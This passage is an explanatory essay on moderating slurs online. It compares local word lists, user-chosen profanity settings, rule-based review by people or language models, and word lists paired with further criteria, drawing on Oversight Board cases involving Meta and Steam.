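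**Local lists** can include words that outsiders have never heard of and leave out foreign words that do no harm locally. But they need knowledgeable staff in every language, and people take their languages with them when they move, like the Turkish speaker in Berlin. Asking local people also doesn't settle whose view should count. Some Polish speakers maintain that *murzyn* is neutral, and a majority vote might leave out a word that a minority has complained about.

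Local lists can also end up protecting politicians from insults, which governments would often welcome. Meta listed a Turkish phrase meaning "servant of the British" as a slur, but the Oversight Board found that people had long used it as political criticism and that it didn't attack anyone for their ethnicity or religion.

**User-chosen settings.** When a word's only harm is a reader's discomfort, that reader is the best judge of how bad it is. Someone who hates "fuck" can hide it without affecting anyone else's conversation. The case for user-chosen settings is much weaker for attacks on people. Engadget's *Steam's profanity filters put you in control of chat content* objects that Valve leaves users to protect themselves and does nothing to stop the offensive message. GamesBeat's *Steam chat tool removes slurs, but it should remove the slur users* makes a similar complaint.

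They have a point, because a player who hides slurs may not notice a stranger's threats, and everyone else in the game can still read the abuse and may come to think less of the group it targets. Settings also do little for people who never open the menu, so the company's default still matters a great deal. These objections would be much weaker if a site let readers hide swearing but removed attacks itself.

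A reviewer or language model could apply a written rule, such as "remove attacks on people for their ethnicity", to every post instead of checking posts against a word list. In principle, this would leave up harmless posts about split peas, catch slurs that nobody has listed yet, and adapt when a word changes its meaning. However, current systems often misjudge reclaimed slurs.

People may also find the context unclear. Facebook removed a Burmese post that swore about *ta-yote*, which it took to mean Chinese people. The Oversight Board pointed out that the word can also mean the Chinese state, and swearing at a government is ordinary political speech.

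Decisions made without a list are also harder to challenge and correct. In the Kenyan case, the Board could ask when and why Meta had listed a particular word, and Meta could fix the problem by deleting one entry. If a language model had removed the comment based on the comment as a whole, there would have been no entry to delete, and Meta would have had to rewrite its policy or retrain the model, then test whether the change had caused new mistakes elsewhere.

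A filter can also use a word list to find posts to check, then apply other criteria to decide what to do with them. Meta used to presume that a post broke its rules if it used *shaheed*, an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", to describe someone on the company's list of dangerous people. In its report for the second half of 2025, Meta says its internal guidance now calls for removing such a post when it also shows a weapon, expresses an intention to use or carry one, or refers to a violent event that Meta has designated. Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation are exempt.

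A similar rule for slurs could require a second sign of an attack, such as a threat or a message to a stranger who has not replied. It would miss attacks that consist only of a slur, and it would miss others because most signs of contempt are harder to recognize than a rifle in a photograph.
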